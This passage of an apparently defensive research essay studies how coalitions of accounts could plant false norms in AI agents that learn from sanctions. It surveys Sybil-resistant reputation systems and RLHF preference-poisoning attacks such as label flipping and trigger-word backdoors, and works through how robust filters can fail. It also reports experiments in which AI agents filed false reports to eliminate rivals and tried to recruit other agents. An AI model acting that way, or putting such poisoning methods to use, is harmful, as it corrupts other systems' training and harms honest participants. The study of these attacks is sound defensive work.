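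Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. A dishonest seller has to do this to keep trading, but the firm may not need to, because if the marketplace bans one of its accounts for harassment, the newcomer still believes the rule that the account helped to teach. A designer could keep such beliefs from outlasting the ban by storing the source of every sanction, so that the newcomer can recalculate its beliefs whenever the marketplace bans an account.

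Orchestrated attacks, in which colluders divide up the work, are the hardest to counter. Hoffman and colleagues describe an oscillation attack, in which one team builds its reputation by behaving honestly while another cheats, and the teams later swap roles. For example, four of the firm's accounts could punish morning listings this week while the other eight traded fairly and listed after lunch. Two colluders in such a scheme may never deal with each other directly, so a search for tight groups of accounts can miss them. The survey concludes that a perfect defence appears to be an open problem.

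### Why false identities are hard to keep out

All of these attacks become easier with more identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether the members of a network could exclude false identities without a central authority. Because members know one another only through messages, two identities can directly prove that they are different parties only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once or storing two large files.

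Douceur proved that resource tests let some fake identities through. The tests must be easy enough for the weakest honest member to pass, so a party with twelve times that member's resources can pass as twelve members. Everyone must also be tested at the same time. Otherwise one machine can pass, free up its resources and pass again under any number of other names.

Letting members vouch for one another does not solve the problem. If the network accepts anyone whom ten accepted members vouch for, ten colluding members can admit an unlimited number of false identities. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can exploit honest members who run their tests at different times. The attacker presents one name to the first ten members, a second name to the next ten, and so on. Among the marketplace's 188 honest sellers, the attacker could get eighteen names accepted.

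Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about members' resources and coordination. The marketplace has an operator that could check who owns each account, whereas an open registry like ERC-8004 has no one who could do this. But the operator's check would expose only a firm that runs twelve accounts, not twelve separate sellers with genuine identity documents who secretly agree to act together.

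### Scores that extra identities cannot raise

A network that can't exclude false identities might still calculate scores in a way that makes those identities useless. Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that this is impossible for a large class of systems, called symmetric systems. Traupman describes these as systems where scores stay the same when someone relabels the members. Scores in a symmetric system depend only on the pattern of ratings, and no member gets special treatment.

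The proof relies on an attacker's ability to copy the whole network. Suppose a low-ranked seller creates a false twin for every member and has the twins rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network now has two identical halves. Swapping the names between them would not change the pattern of ratings, so a symmetric system must give each twin the same score as its original. The attacker therefore owns an account that ranks level with the best seller. A symmetric system can prevent this only by ranking everyone equally, which would make the ranking useless to buyers.

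An asymmetric system can resist false identities by starting from someone it already trusts. One method treats trust as water flowing through pipes, with wider pipes where one member trusts another more. A member's score is the largest flow that can reach them from the trusted starting point. Trust can reach an attacker's false identities only through the attacker, so none of them can score higher than the attacker does.

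*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that this limits each identity's score but not the total. A hundred false identities could each receive the attacker's score. A buyer who wants the best single seller can ignore them all, but a norm learner usually adds up the sanctioners who object, so a hundred accounts with mediocre scores could outvote a few with excellent ones. A system can therefore be Sybil-proof in this sense and still leave a norm learner open to manipulation.

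Their paper also revisits a theorem by Seuken and Parkes, whose proof shows why newcomers are hard to handle. Suppose a buyer trusts Jan, and an honest stranger earns a little of that trust by doing some work for Jan. If Jan is an attacker, he can invent a second stranger and report the same work. The buyer sees identical evidence about both strangers, so any system that gives weight to the real one's work must do the same for the invented one. Stannat and colleagues object to the conclusion that the attack takes no work, because Jan first had to do real work for the buyer. They show that the theorem no longer holds as stated once that work is counted. The firm would likewise have to win some real trust before its invented sellers could benefit from it.

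### Charging for identities

According to Yao and colleagues, designers can either prevent extra identities from bringing extra influence or make them cost as much as that influence is worth. For the noon rule, we can estimate how many identities the firm would need.

Take the tolerant learner that expects 30% enforcement and 1% stray punishment, and has seen nine of thirty morning listings punished. Now suppose that it can verify who owns each account, and counts each owner only once, however many punishments that owner issues. Judging by punishments alone, it would reach these odds:

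| Separate owners behind the nine punishments | Odds for the noon rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 116 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 250 to 1 |

Identity verification would stop the firm if it had to act under one name, but the firm could get around it with three willing people. If each verified identity cost 200 dollars to obtain and use, planting the rule would cost about 600 dollars, compared with about 50 cents for the nine punishments as ratings on the Ethereum registry. That would still not deter a firm that expected to take thousands of dollars of trade from a rival, and every honest newcomer would have to pay the 200 dollars too.

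A refundable deposit would be fairer, since only members who misbehave would lose it. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies deposits in blockchain networks where participants take on duties for several services and forfeit money for misconduct. It proves that no rule for confiscating deposits can stop both an attacker who keeps some identities out of the attack and one who attacks with several. The firm could use either approach, by keeping its best accounts clean or by spreading the punishments across all twelve. The marketplace is a harder case in one respect, because it would have to decide that an honest-looking one-star rating was an offence, whereas a blockchain network has to define misconduct before it can confiscate anyone's deposit.

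For AI agents, verification could at least show whose orders an agent is following. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of software to manage an agent's dealings with other people's agents. It is built on identities that nobody can forge, and every message carries a signature that shows which agent sent it and which person or organisation that agent represents. The newcomer could then see that twelve critics of morning listings all worked for one firm.

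It would learn less about critics with different owners. In one of the group's experiments, several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about a single weekday, and an adversary combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's week. In every run, the professor's agent disclosed when the professor was available and named events on the calendar. Each request looked reasonable, and the harm came from combining the answers, which the agent couldn't see. Likewise, a complaint about a morning listing looks ordinary to the newcomer that reads it.

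### Following links of trust

A learner could check how each sanctioner is connected to people the learner already trusts, instead of checking identity papers. Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, built SumUp, which does this for votes on online content using a trust graph, a map of which users trust which others. SumUp limits the number of bogus votes an attacker can cast to about the number of links between the attacker's accounts and honest users.

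This suits norm inference better than a limit on individual scores, because it restricts the coalition's total influence. If only two links joined the firm's accounts to honest sellers, the firm would get two votes whether it had twelve accounts or twelve thousand. By the arithmetic above, two votes would leave the noon rule improbable.

But a third link would make the rule probable, so the defence depends on what counts as a link. If each completed sale created one, the firm could collect dozens by selling cameras below cost. A link would be much harder to acquire if it required an honest seller to stake some of their own reputation on the other account. Honest sellers would also have fewer links of this kind, and many would have no say because nobody had vouched for them.

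A newcomer who knows nobody also needs someone to start from. EigenTrust starts from a few members whom its designers trust in advance. Hoffman and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over one of them can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. For a norm learner, the starting point also affects whose norms it learns. If the newcomer begins with its owner's friends, who all sell vintage cameras, it may pick up their customs and miss those of people who sell phones. A buyer looking for reliable sellers can tolerate this bias, but a newcomer trying to learn what the whole market disapproves of would be observing the wrong group.

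### Limiting what strangers can do

A system can also let strangers in but give them little influence at first. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* presents such an algorithm, the Influence Limiter, for systems that recommend films, books or articles.

Suppose the system predicts that Maria will give a film three stars, and a stranger's rating raises the prediction to four. If Maria then gives the film five, the stranger earns credit for making the prediction more accurate. If she gives it two, the stranger loses credit for making it less accurate. On each new film, the algorithm limits the stranger's influence so that the worst possible harm is no greater than the credit earned so far plus a small starting allowance.

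A designer chooses how much total damage, *c*, to tolerate from an attacker with *n* false identities, and gives each identity an allowance of *c* / *n*. Together, the identities cannot do more immediate damage than *c*, however the attacker uses them. This guarantee holds however many raters are honest.

Honest strangers also start with almost no influence, so the system wastes some of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of *n* / *c*, and that every algorithm with the same guarantee must lose information at that rate in the worst case. This happens because an informed rater and a random guesser look alike until they have rated many items. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of false identities, because it would have to ignore every honest rater as well.

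The same problem appears in the marketplace. Suppose nine honest sellers, all strangers to the newcomer, each punish one violation of a genuine unwritten norm. To learn the norm that week, the newcomer must give each stranger enough influence that nine together are persuasive. But then nine of the firm's twelve accounts would be equally persuasive if each punished one morning listing. The newcomer has the same evidence about both groups, so no limit on a stranger's influence can admit the honest sellers and exclude the firm's accounts.

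A limit on each account's influence still prevents one or two accounts from planting a rule alone. An attacker needs more accounts, so it matters how hard they are to obtain. The limit also slows the attack if accounts have to earn credit before they gain more influence. In a film recommender, the user's own opinion of the films decides which accounts earn credit, but a newcomer learning norms needs some other way to decide which sanctioners have been right.

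### Keeping a record of false reports

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* is the most direct test of track records among AI agents. Ye and Steinhardt simulated three environments. In one, agents advertise products on social media and compete for users' votes. In another, chatbot services compete to give the better answer to the same request. In the third, fishing firms share a lake that overfishing can ruin. The researchers gave the agents written norms for each environment, adapted from real rules such as Meta's advertising policies. Any agent could report another for breaking them, and an agent that lost its place earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

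Half of the agents were bad. The researchers produced one kind of bad agent by training a language model on examples of bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reporting. They produced three other kinds through instructions, either telling the agents to win at all costs, hinting that they could misuse reports, or telling them outright to do so. The four kinds of bad agent in three environments gave twelve settings.

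Under the simplest mechanism, any report removed its target. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the norms more often than good agents. In the advertising and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports, and good agents lost their places nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained the bad agents to misuse reports, but some wrote in their reasoning that reporting could eliminate competitors. In rare cases, they tried to persuade other agents to file reports, which is a first step towards a coalition.

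The same agents reported mostly real violations in the fishing environment. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the abuse was strategic. An advertiser gains from removing any rival, but a fishing firm gains most from removing rivals that overfish. Agents that had merely been told to win at all costs were not so selective, and their false reports removed most firms from the lake within three rounds.

The researchers then compared this mechanism, which they call Naive, with four others. A score of 1 in the table means a mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. Higher scores mean it removed more violators for each innocent agent removed.

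| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Worst score | Best score | Settings where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The target is out | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | A small language model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | The reporter's record decides whether a check takes place | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
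| EscRepVote | As RepVote, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

Backfire did best when the bad agents had hints or instructions to misuse reports, because they kept filing false reports, which got them removed. It failed when honest mistakes mattered more. A good agent lost its place, just as a habitual liar would, if it filed one inaccurate report or if the small model wrongly rejected an accurate one. Among chatbots trained on bad advice and insecure code, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than chance and the lowest result in the study. It also did worse than Naive among advertisers told to win at all costs.

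RepVote instead gives each agent a reputation, *ρ*, which depends on how many of its past reports the checker upheld (*v*) and rejected (*f*):

- RepVote: *ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)
- EscRepVote: *ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × *f*(*f* + 1) / 2)

Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the mechanism adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and a check takes place once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a bad record needs others to report the same target. In EscRepVote, the penalty is *k* for the first false report, 2*k* for the second, 3*k* for the third, and so on, with *k* set to 3.

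Suppose an agent has filed four valid reports and two false ones. Under RepVote its reputation is 6 / 9, or 0.67, the same as when it started. The agent can keep filing one false report for every two valid ones without lowering its reputation. Under EscRepVote its reputation is 6 / 16, or 0.375, and the agent can no longer trigger a check by itself.

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other, where advertisers were told to win at all costs, it came third with a score of 3.25, behind RepVote's 3.26. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight settings. A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect would have good reason to choose it.

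Ye and Steinhardt analyse EscRepVote one agent at a time and state that their analysis does not cover coordinated attacks. Their formulas suggest how a coalition could benefit. A single agent that files 300 reports can include at most nine false ones without finishing below its starting reputation. If it splits the work among 42 identities, each can file six valid reports and one false one and keep its starting reputation, for a total of 42 false reports. Poor reputations also add up, so two agents at 0.375 together reach 0.75, which is enough to trigger a check.

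In their simulations, a false report must still pass a check before it leads to a removal. The noon rule would be a problem even if that check worked perfectly.

### What would make a punishment false?

In these experiments, a checker that has the norms in writing upholds or rejects reports. The Influence Limiter relies on what Maria thinks of the film, and a file-sharing network can check whether a file was genuine. In each case, something other than the reports determines who was right.

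A newcomer trying to learn unwritten norms has nothing comparable. It can confirm that a seller listed a camera at nine, but whether the seller deserved a one-star rating for it depends on whether the market has a noon rule, which is what the newcomer is trying to find out.

It could check each punishment against the posted rules. The firm's accounts would then lose their reputations quickly, since no posted rule mentions the time of day. After three punishments, an account with no other record would fall to 0.095 under EscRepVote. But suppose sellers really do disapprove of reposting the same listing every hour to stay at the top of the page. The sellers who enforce that custom would lose their reputations just as quickly, and the newcomer would never learn a norm that wasn't already in the rules.

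It could instead treat a punishment as valid if other accounts punish the same thing. A track record would then measure agreement with other sanctioners, and a coalition can supply as much agreement as it likes. Suppose one of the firm's accounts has punished nine morning listings, and another of its accounts did the same each time. The first account's reputation under EscRepVote would be 11/12, or 0.92. An honest seller who has objected to six things and found support for four would have a reputation of 0.375, so the formula would give the firm's account more than twice as much weight.

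It would not help the newcomer to trust accounts whose punishments correctly predict what the market will punish next week. The firm knows what it will punish next week, so its accounts would predict very accurately.

TrustGuard has a filter that discards ratings that differ from those the user has seen from others or would have given based on their own experience. Hoffman and colleagues describe it as a defence against small coalitions. The firm is a small coalition, with 6% of the accounts, but it may issue most of the punishments that the newcomer sees. The filter could then discard the honest punishments.

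The newcomer could count silence as disagreement, since most sellers who see a morning listing do nothing. This would lower the firm's reputation, but it would also penalise anyone who enforces a genuine norm that most people don't bother to enforce. On Reddit, moderators removed about a tenth of the comments that broke widely shared norms, so a moderator who removed them consistently would seem to be enforcing a norm that others don't share.

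### Judging sanctioners by the rules everyone knows

The newcomer can check some of the marketplace's norms, because its posted rules forbid counterfeits and late shipping. An account that accurately reports counterfeits has shown that it pays attention and tells the truth about at least one kind of offence. The newcomer could use an account's record on the posted rules alone to decide how much weight to give its punishments of other things, including morning listings.

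This would screen out careless accounts, accounts that make false accusations out of private grudges, and new accounts. It would not catch a patient firm, whose twelve accounts could report counterfeits accurately for months before they began sanctioning morning listings. EscRepVote's growing penalties would never affect these accounts, because a record limited to posted rules would contain no false reports. Yao and colleagues recommend keeping separate reputations for different kinds of transaction, for a related reason. A seller can be scrupulous about shipping and still lie about what other traders disapprove of.

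To build a record, the firm would at least have to do useful work before it could do harm. An account needs nine accurate reports to raise its reputation to 0.92, and an orderly market may not have many counterfeits to find. The firm could produce its own by selling fakes through one account and reporting them with the others. Hoffman and colleagues describe colluders who generate real events among themselves to obtain verifiable feedback. But the account that sold the fakes would lose its place in the market, so building a good record this way would be expensive if identities are expensive.

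The defences are therefore more useful together. A limit on each account's influence means the firm needs several identities. Verification makes each identity cost money, and requiring a record on known norms means each takes time to prepare. None of these defences lets the newcomer recognise the noon rule as fake, but together they raise the cost of planting it from a few cents to perhaps several hundred dollars, and they add some months of honest service. This might be enough to protect a market in second-hand cameras, but probably not one where a planted rule could be worth millions. Ye and Steinhardt did not test their mechanisms on unwritten norms, so how well this combination would work is a guess.

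A market operator can also post explicit rules so that newcomers have less to infer. If the rules said that sellers may list at any hour, anyone could check that a punishment for listing at nine was wrong, and the firm's accounts would lose their reputations under EscRepVote as fast as any other false accuser. Chugh and colleagues go further, proposing that agents working together on high-value tasks agree on formal contracts that specify who may do what and when. Both remedies require someone to think of the rule in advance, but a coalition can choose any arbitrary rule, including one that nobody has thought of.

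## Which defences carry over from work on poisoned preference feedback?

Companies train chatbots on preference feedback, which is people's judgements of which of two AI outputs is better. Like sanctions, these judgements express strangers' approval or disapproval. Researchers have spent several years studying how a dishonest rater could corrupt this feedback. They have measured their attacks more precisely than anyone has measured an attack on norm inference, and they state the assumptions behind their defences. None of them tested a defence on sanctions, but we can check whether sanctions would meet those assumptions.

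### How ratings train a model

A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Thousands of these choices are used to train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The usual formula puts the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is A's score minus B's. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of two means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters preferred A 50 times out of 60, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 50/10, about 1.6, which gives a probability of 83%.

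The company then trains its chatbot to write answers that score highly, while keeping it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly. Some methods use upvotes and downvotes on single answers instead of comparisons.

A malicious rater can corrupt preference feedback without access to the company's code. A hired annotator can report the opposite of their honest judgement, which researchers call flipping a label. An outside contributor can submit misleading pairs for others to judge, and an ordinary user can vote dishonestly.

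### What the attacks achieved

User votes are the preference feedback most like sanctions, because people volunteer them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who could only write prompts and vote on a model's replies. The researchers trained a small open model on 2,000 votes, of which 200 were malicious and favoured false statements about invented creatures. Before training, the model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the change.

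Adding honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. In a test with fake financial news, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when 100 malicious votes were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without the malicious votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does little to counteract them.

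The attack was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 votes were malicious, false content appeared in only 16% of its open-ended answers. With DPO, the 200 malicious votes produced false answers in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones. Insecure code was an exception. The model wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks after 200 malicious votes, perhaps because it already knew the insecure pattern and only had to start preferring it. A newcomer that switches its listings from nine o'clock to noon also already knows how to do both.

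Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a theoretical result from *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) that the number of poisoned comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The finding about dilution probably differs from this result because the attackers have different goals. An attacker who wants to control a model's whole behaviour has to outweigh the honest data on every subject, while one who wants to plant a single claim has to outweigh only the honest data about that claim, and there may be hardly any.

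Yang and colleagues studied an attacker who can only flip labels on existing comparisons. They took 50 comparisons from a dataset of real human preferences and built a test in which flipping seven labels would produce the model the attacker wanted. Their algorithms found the right seven, and the resulting model was about 19 times closer to the attacker's target than to the model trained on honest labels. They also proved that a limited number of flips cannot reach a distant target if each comparison has little influence and different comparisons push the model in different directions. The second condition does not hold for selective sanctioning, because every punishment of a morning listing pushes the learner the same way.

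Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few labels an attacker needs to flip. They began with an attack that flips 5% of labels to make a chatbot's answers longer, then searched for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. On two large datasets, they needed 8% to 30% fewer flips. The answers still became longer, although the effect shrank on one dataset. The reduction depends on having many more comparisons than features (the numbers a model uses to describe an answer), because many different sets of flips then lead to the same scores. A norm learner that describes a listing only by its hour, its price and a few other details would meet that condition.

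They started from RankPoison, an attack introduced in *RLHFPoison* (2023). Other early studies showed that poisoning can be hard to detect. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), researchers poisoned 0.5% of the training data with a secret trigger word. The reward model's accuracy stayed at about 74% on ordinary comparisons, but on comparisons containing the trigger it fell from 73% to between 42% and 54%, depending on the attacker's strategy. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reports that in PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, models also responded to variations on a trigger that they had never seen in training. Later work has made the threat more realistic by calculating which attacks take the least effort and by showing that ordinary users can carry some of them out.

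### Labels on request, sanctions by choice

A trainer who collects preference labels decides which pairs people judge, who judges them and how many each person gets. If 200 raters judge 50 pairs each, a coalition of twelve can supply only 600 of the 10,000 labels, or 6%. The marketplace's sellers issue sanctions unprompted and without a limit on how many, so the firm's twelve accounts might supply 6% of the sanctions the newcomer sees, or all of them.

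Being asked also makes honest people speak up. If the operator asked all 200 sellers whether a nine o'clock listing was acceptable, the firm's twelve objections would be outnumbered by 188 approvals. When sellers volunteer their reactions, only the twelve complaints are recorded. A missing label means only that the trainer didn't ask, but a missing sanction could mean approval, indifference, fear of retaliation or that nobody was looking. If the learner counts silence as approval, it will miss rarely enforced norms, but if it ignores silence, almost all its evidence will come from the coalition.

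Choosing the occasion would help the firm even if it never lied. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used people's past judgements to decide who would judge which item. They kept everyone's workload and the number of judges per item fixed, and every judgement was truthful. In one test, 104 people judged whether a chatbot's responses were unsafe. Choosing who judged what raised the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 16% to 72%. In three other versions of the test, the shift was only five to nine percentage points, and one of those shifts could have been due to chance.

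A sanctioner has similar control over its own judgements. The firm could limit its complaints to real faults, such as blurred photographs and vague descriptions, in listings posted before noon. Each complaint would be honest and accurate, but a learner that recorded the hour and the punishment, and not the faults, would infer the noon rule.

In other ways, sanctions are harder to fake than labels. An annotator can flip a label in private with one click, but the firm has to wait for a morning listing or stage one itself, and other sellers can see what it does and object. A sanction also lacks the comparison that a preference label makes between two answers to the same prompt, so the newcomer may blame the price or the camera instead of the hour.

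### Fifty false sanctions in ten thousand records

Corruption-robust estimation assumes that an attacker can change records in any way, but can change at most a share ε of them. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) fit the scores to the data, set aside the share ε of records that fit worst, refit the scores to the rest, and repeat until the fit stops improving much. They prove that the result is close to the best possible if ε is small and the data cover every feature well.

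Suppose the newcomer has 10,000 records, each of which describes an act and whether it drew punishment. The coalition has issued 50 false sanctions, so ε is 0.5%. If all 50 fall on one kind of act, their effect depends on how common that act is:

| Times the act appears in the 10,000 records | False sanctions as a share of its records |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.8% |
| 600 | 8% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 60 | 83% |

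If the act in the last row is listing between three and four in the morning, the coalition punished 50 of these listings and nobody punished the other ten. A learner that scores each kind of act separately would estimate that such listings draw punishment 83% of the time.

The robust method then sets aside the 50 records that fit worst. The coalition's records fit well because the learner now predicts punishment. The learner gave each of the ten unpunished listings only a 17% chance of going unpunished, so the method will probably set them aside. If it does, every remaining record of the act is a punishment, the estimate rises to 100%, and the defence has strengthened the planted rule. Setting aside the 50 false sanctions would have left equally consistent data, but it would have taken five times as many deletions.

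This is consistent with the theorem, because Mandal and colleagues' error bound grows with ε divided by a measure of how well the data cover the features. For a learner that treats each act separately, that measure is the rarest act's share of the records, here 0.6%. With ε at 0.5%, the ratio is 0.83, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about this act. Sanction data will often fail the coverage condition, since people seldom break a rule that works.

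The coalition would need fewer than 50 false sanctions, because the Bayesian learner that expects 30% enforcement would accept the rule after six punishments in sixty listings, which is 0.06% of all records.

Attackers who poison preference data can also confine the damage to one subject. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that flips labels on a chosen topic so that the reward model misjudges answers about it. Abbas and colleagues studied models trained on example answers instead of preferences, and added toxic examples written in African American Vernacular English. The models' replies became more toxic for prompts in that dialect but changed comparatively little for prompts in Standard American English.

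A designer could instead limit corruption separately for each kind of act. If the newcomer counted at most one sanction per account for each kind of act, and treated the surplus listings as unpunished, the coalition's 50 sanctions would count as 12 and the punished share would fall from 83% to 20%. This would protect a learner that waits for a majority, but not the tolerant Bayesian one.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a different defence, which removes the K comparisons whose labels could move the model most if flipped, or gives them less weight. K is the largest number of flips the trainer expects. The method doesn't try to identify which labels an attacker has flipped.

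In a severe test, 30% of 160,000 labels were flipped. When the flips fell on the most influential comparisons, removing those comparisons cut the measured distance between the model and an honestly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular target, removal left the distance only 9% lower than a simpler safeguard that keeps the model near its starting point. When the attack was smaller, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

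The guarantee fails if K is too low. A trainer can estimate K from the raters' workloads, but a marketplace has no such figure. The method also measures influence by how much the two answers in a pair differ, not by how rare their subject is. If the newcomer described each listing only by its type, every record would have the same influence, so influence would give no basis for choosing which records to remove.

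### Noise corrections and filters

As Yang and colleagues point out, most earlier work on robust training deals with random noise or shifts in preferences, not flips chosen by an attacker. A typical noise-robust loss, the formula that training tries to minimise, assumes that every label has the same chance *e* of being wrong. If the true share of one label is *p*, its share in the data will be (1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × (1 − *p*), and the learner can work backwards to find *p*.

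If the newcomer applied this correction to the listings between three and four in the morning, with *e* set to 10%, its estimate would rise from 83% to 92%. The correction assumes that mistakes are random and pull every share towards 50%, so it pushes the estimate away from 50% and, in this case, towards the planted rule. The coalition's false sanctions break this assumption because they all target one act and push the estimate in the same direction. Honest errors in sanction data break it too, since people overlook violations much more often than they punish innocent acts.

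Outlier filters rely on false records looking unusual, and they have a poor history with preference data. *RLHFPoison* considered only a basic filter based on how badly each comparison fits the model, and called defence a challenging research problem. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found detection ineffective because poisoned preferences are hard to recognise. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier work in which attacks got past conventional defences by flipping only 0.3% of the labels.

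Checks on the raters can fail as well. Annotation platforms test raters on questions with known answers and give each rater a trust score. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), Duan, Yao and colleagues attacked image generators with harmless-looking pictures that the model internally associated with something else. Even raters who passed every check and labelled the pictures honestly would teach the model the attacker's association. The attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time. The firm's complaints about morning listings would also pass inspection, because they are accurate.

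A filter that deletes unusual records would often remove sanctions that are evidence of genuine norms. If only 1% of acts draw punishment, for example, every sanction is unusual.

*SAFER* breaks a reward model's internal activity into interpretable features, which lets developers trace doubtful preferences more precisely. A similar tool could show the newcomer's owner that the hour of a listing had begun to influence the newcomer, although the owner would still have to find out whether it should.

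*Best-of-Venom* found that training the reward model and the chatbot on separate data weakened the attack. A norm learner could likewise take its evidence about punishment from one random half of the accounts and its evidence about compliance from the other. No single account could then supply both kinds of evidence, but the firm's twelve accounts would probably fall into both halves, so the firm still could.

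### A separate model for each rater

Combining everyone's labels can give one rater too much influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single rater who misreports can make an existing method for combining diverse preferences perform almost arbitrarily badly. In the paper's example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, which is the kind of feature an arbitrary rule concerns.

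The remedy estimates a separate set of scores for each rater and takes the median score for each feature, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Suppose the 188 honest sellers don't care about morning listings and score them 0, while the firm's twelve accounts score them −100. The average is −6, and the firm could lower it further by exaggerating, but the median would stay at 0.

This works only if the learner has a score from everyone. In the study, each rater judges a set of examples chosen in advance, which must be varied enough to reveal the rater's view of every feature. But sellers choose what to sanction. Suppose the firm's twelve accounts and three honest sellers have punished morning listings. If the newcomer takes the median of those fifteen, it will adopt the noon rule. If it counts the other 185 sellers as indifferent, it won't adopt the rule, but it will also miss any genuine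 norm that fewer than half of the sellers enforce.

The guarantee also covers only a rater acting alone, who gains little by misreporting while everyone else's answers stay the same. It doesn't cover coalitions whose members change their answers together, and it assumes that each account belongs to a different person. A firm that could open 189 accounts would outnumber the 188 honest sellers and control the median.

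Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any method that removes every incentive for *k* raters to misreport delivers, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible benefit. Their proof treats the raters as voters and uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. Their median method avoids this limit by allowing a small incentive to misreport and relying on further assumptions about the available choices.

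### Choosing whom to ask

Other researchers have designed payments that make honest labels the most profitable choice for raters, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many cases. They seem even less practical for sanctions, because nobody hires the sanctioners, and a firm that plants a norm to exclude a competitor might earn more from doing so than any operator would pay for honesty. An alternative is to give accurate raters more weight, but when norms are unwritten, there is nothing to check an account's record of sanctions against.

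*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that a platform must design its incentives, sampling and way of combining answers to withstand manipulation. Sampling looks easiest to adapt. Liu and colleagues also tested assignments on a dataset of hazard ratings for road videos. They trained one model on assignments chosen to raise the ratings and another on assignments chosen to lower them, and the models' scores differed by 7.04 points on a 100-point scale. When a rule that ignored past judgements determined half of the assignments, the gap fell to 2.76 points, with no loss of data.

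A marketplace can't assign sellers to do the punishing, but a newcomer can ask them for their opinions. Before adopting the noon rule, it could pick ten of the 200 sellers at random and ask whether they would object to a morning listing. On average, fewer than one of the ten would belong to the firm, and the chance of the firm's accounts forming a majority is about two in a million. Defences that use medians or rely on a limit on the corrupted share are much better suited to requested judgements like these than to volunteered ones.

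Drawing lots works only if the operator limits the number of false identities, since each extra account is another chance to be selected. Some sellers may also ignore the question, or say they don't mind a practice they actually punish. The newcomer would also have to ask about each rule before adopting it, because a random check of past acts would usually miss rare acts. A sample of 100 of the 10,000 records would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 60 listings between three and four in the morning.

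## Can a learner tell staged punishment from sincere punishment?

Identity checks, track records and robust estimation all treat a sanction as data that may be bad. But somebody also chose to impose the sanction, so a learner can ask why. People often do this. An office worker who sees a manager shout at a colleague wonders what the colleague did wrong and whether the manager has a grudge.

### Judging the punisher along with the act

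Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a mathematical model of this reasoning. In their model, an observer assumes that a punisher gives each possible response a value, roughly as follows:

value = attitude to the target × effect on the target + concern for justice × fit between the response and the act's wrongness + selfishness × gain to the punisher

The observer also assumes that punishers usually choose the response with the highest value. After seeing the choice, the observer simultaneously updates beliefs about how wrong the act was and about the punisher's attitude, concern for justice and selfishness.

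Suppose a teacher gives her favourite pupil a detention for an act unfamiliar to an observer. Favouritism would have made her lenient and she gains nothing from the punishment, so the act was probably wrong. If she dislikes the pupil, her dislike explains the detention and the observer learns less about the act.

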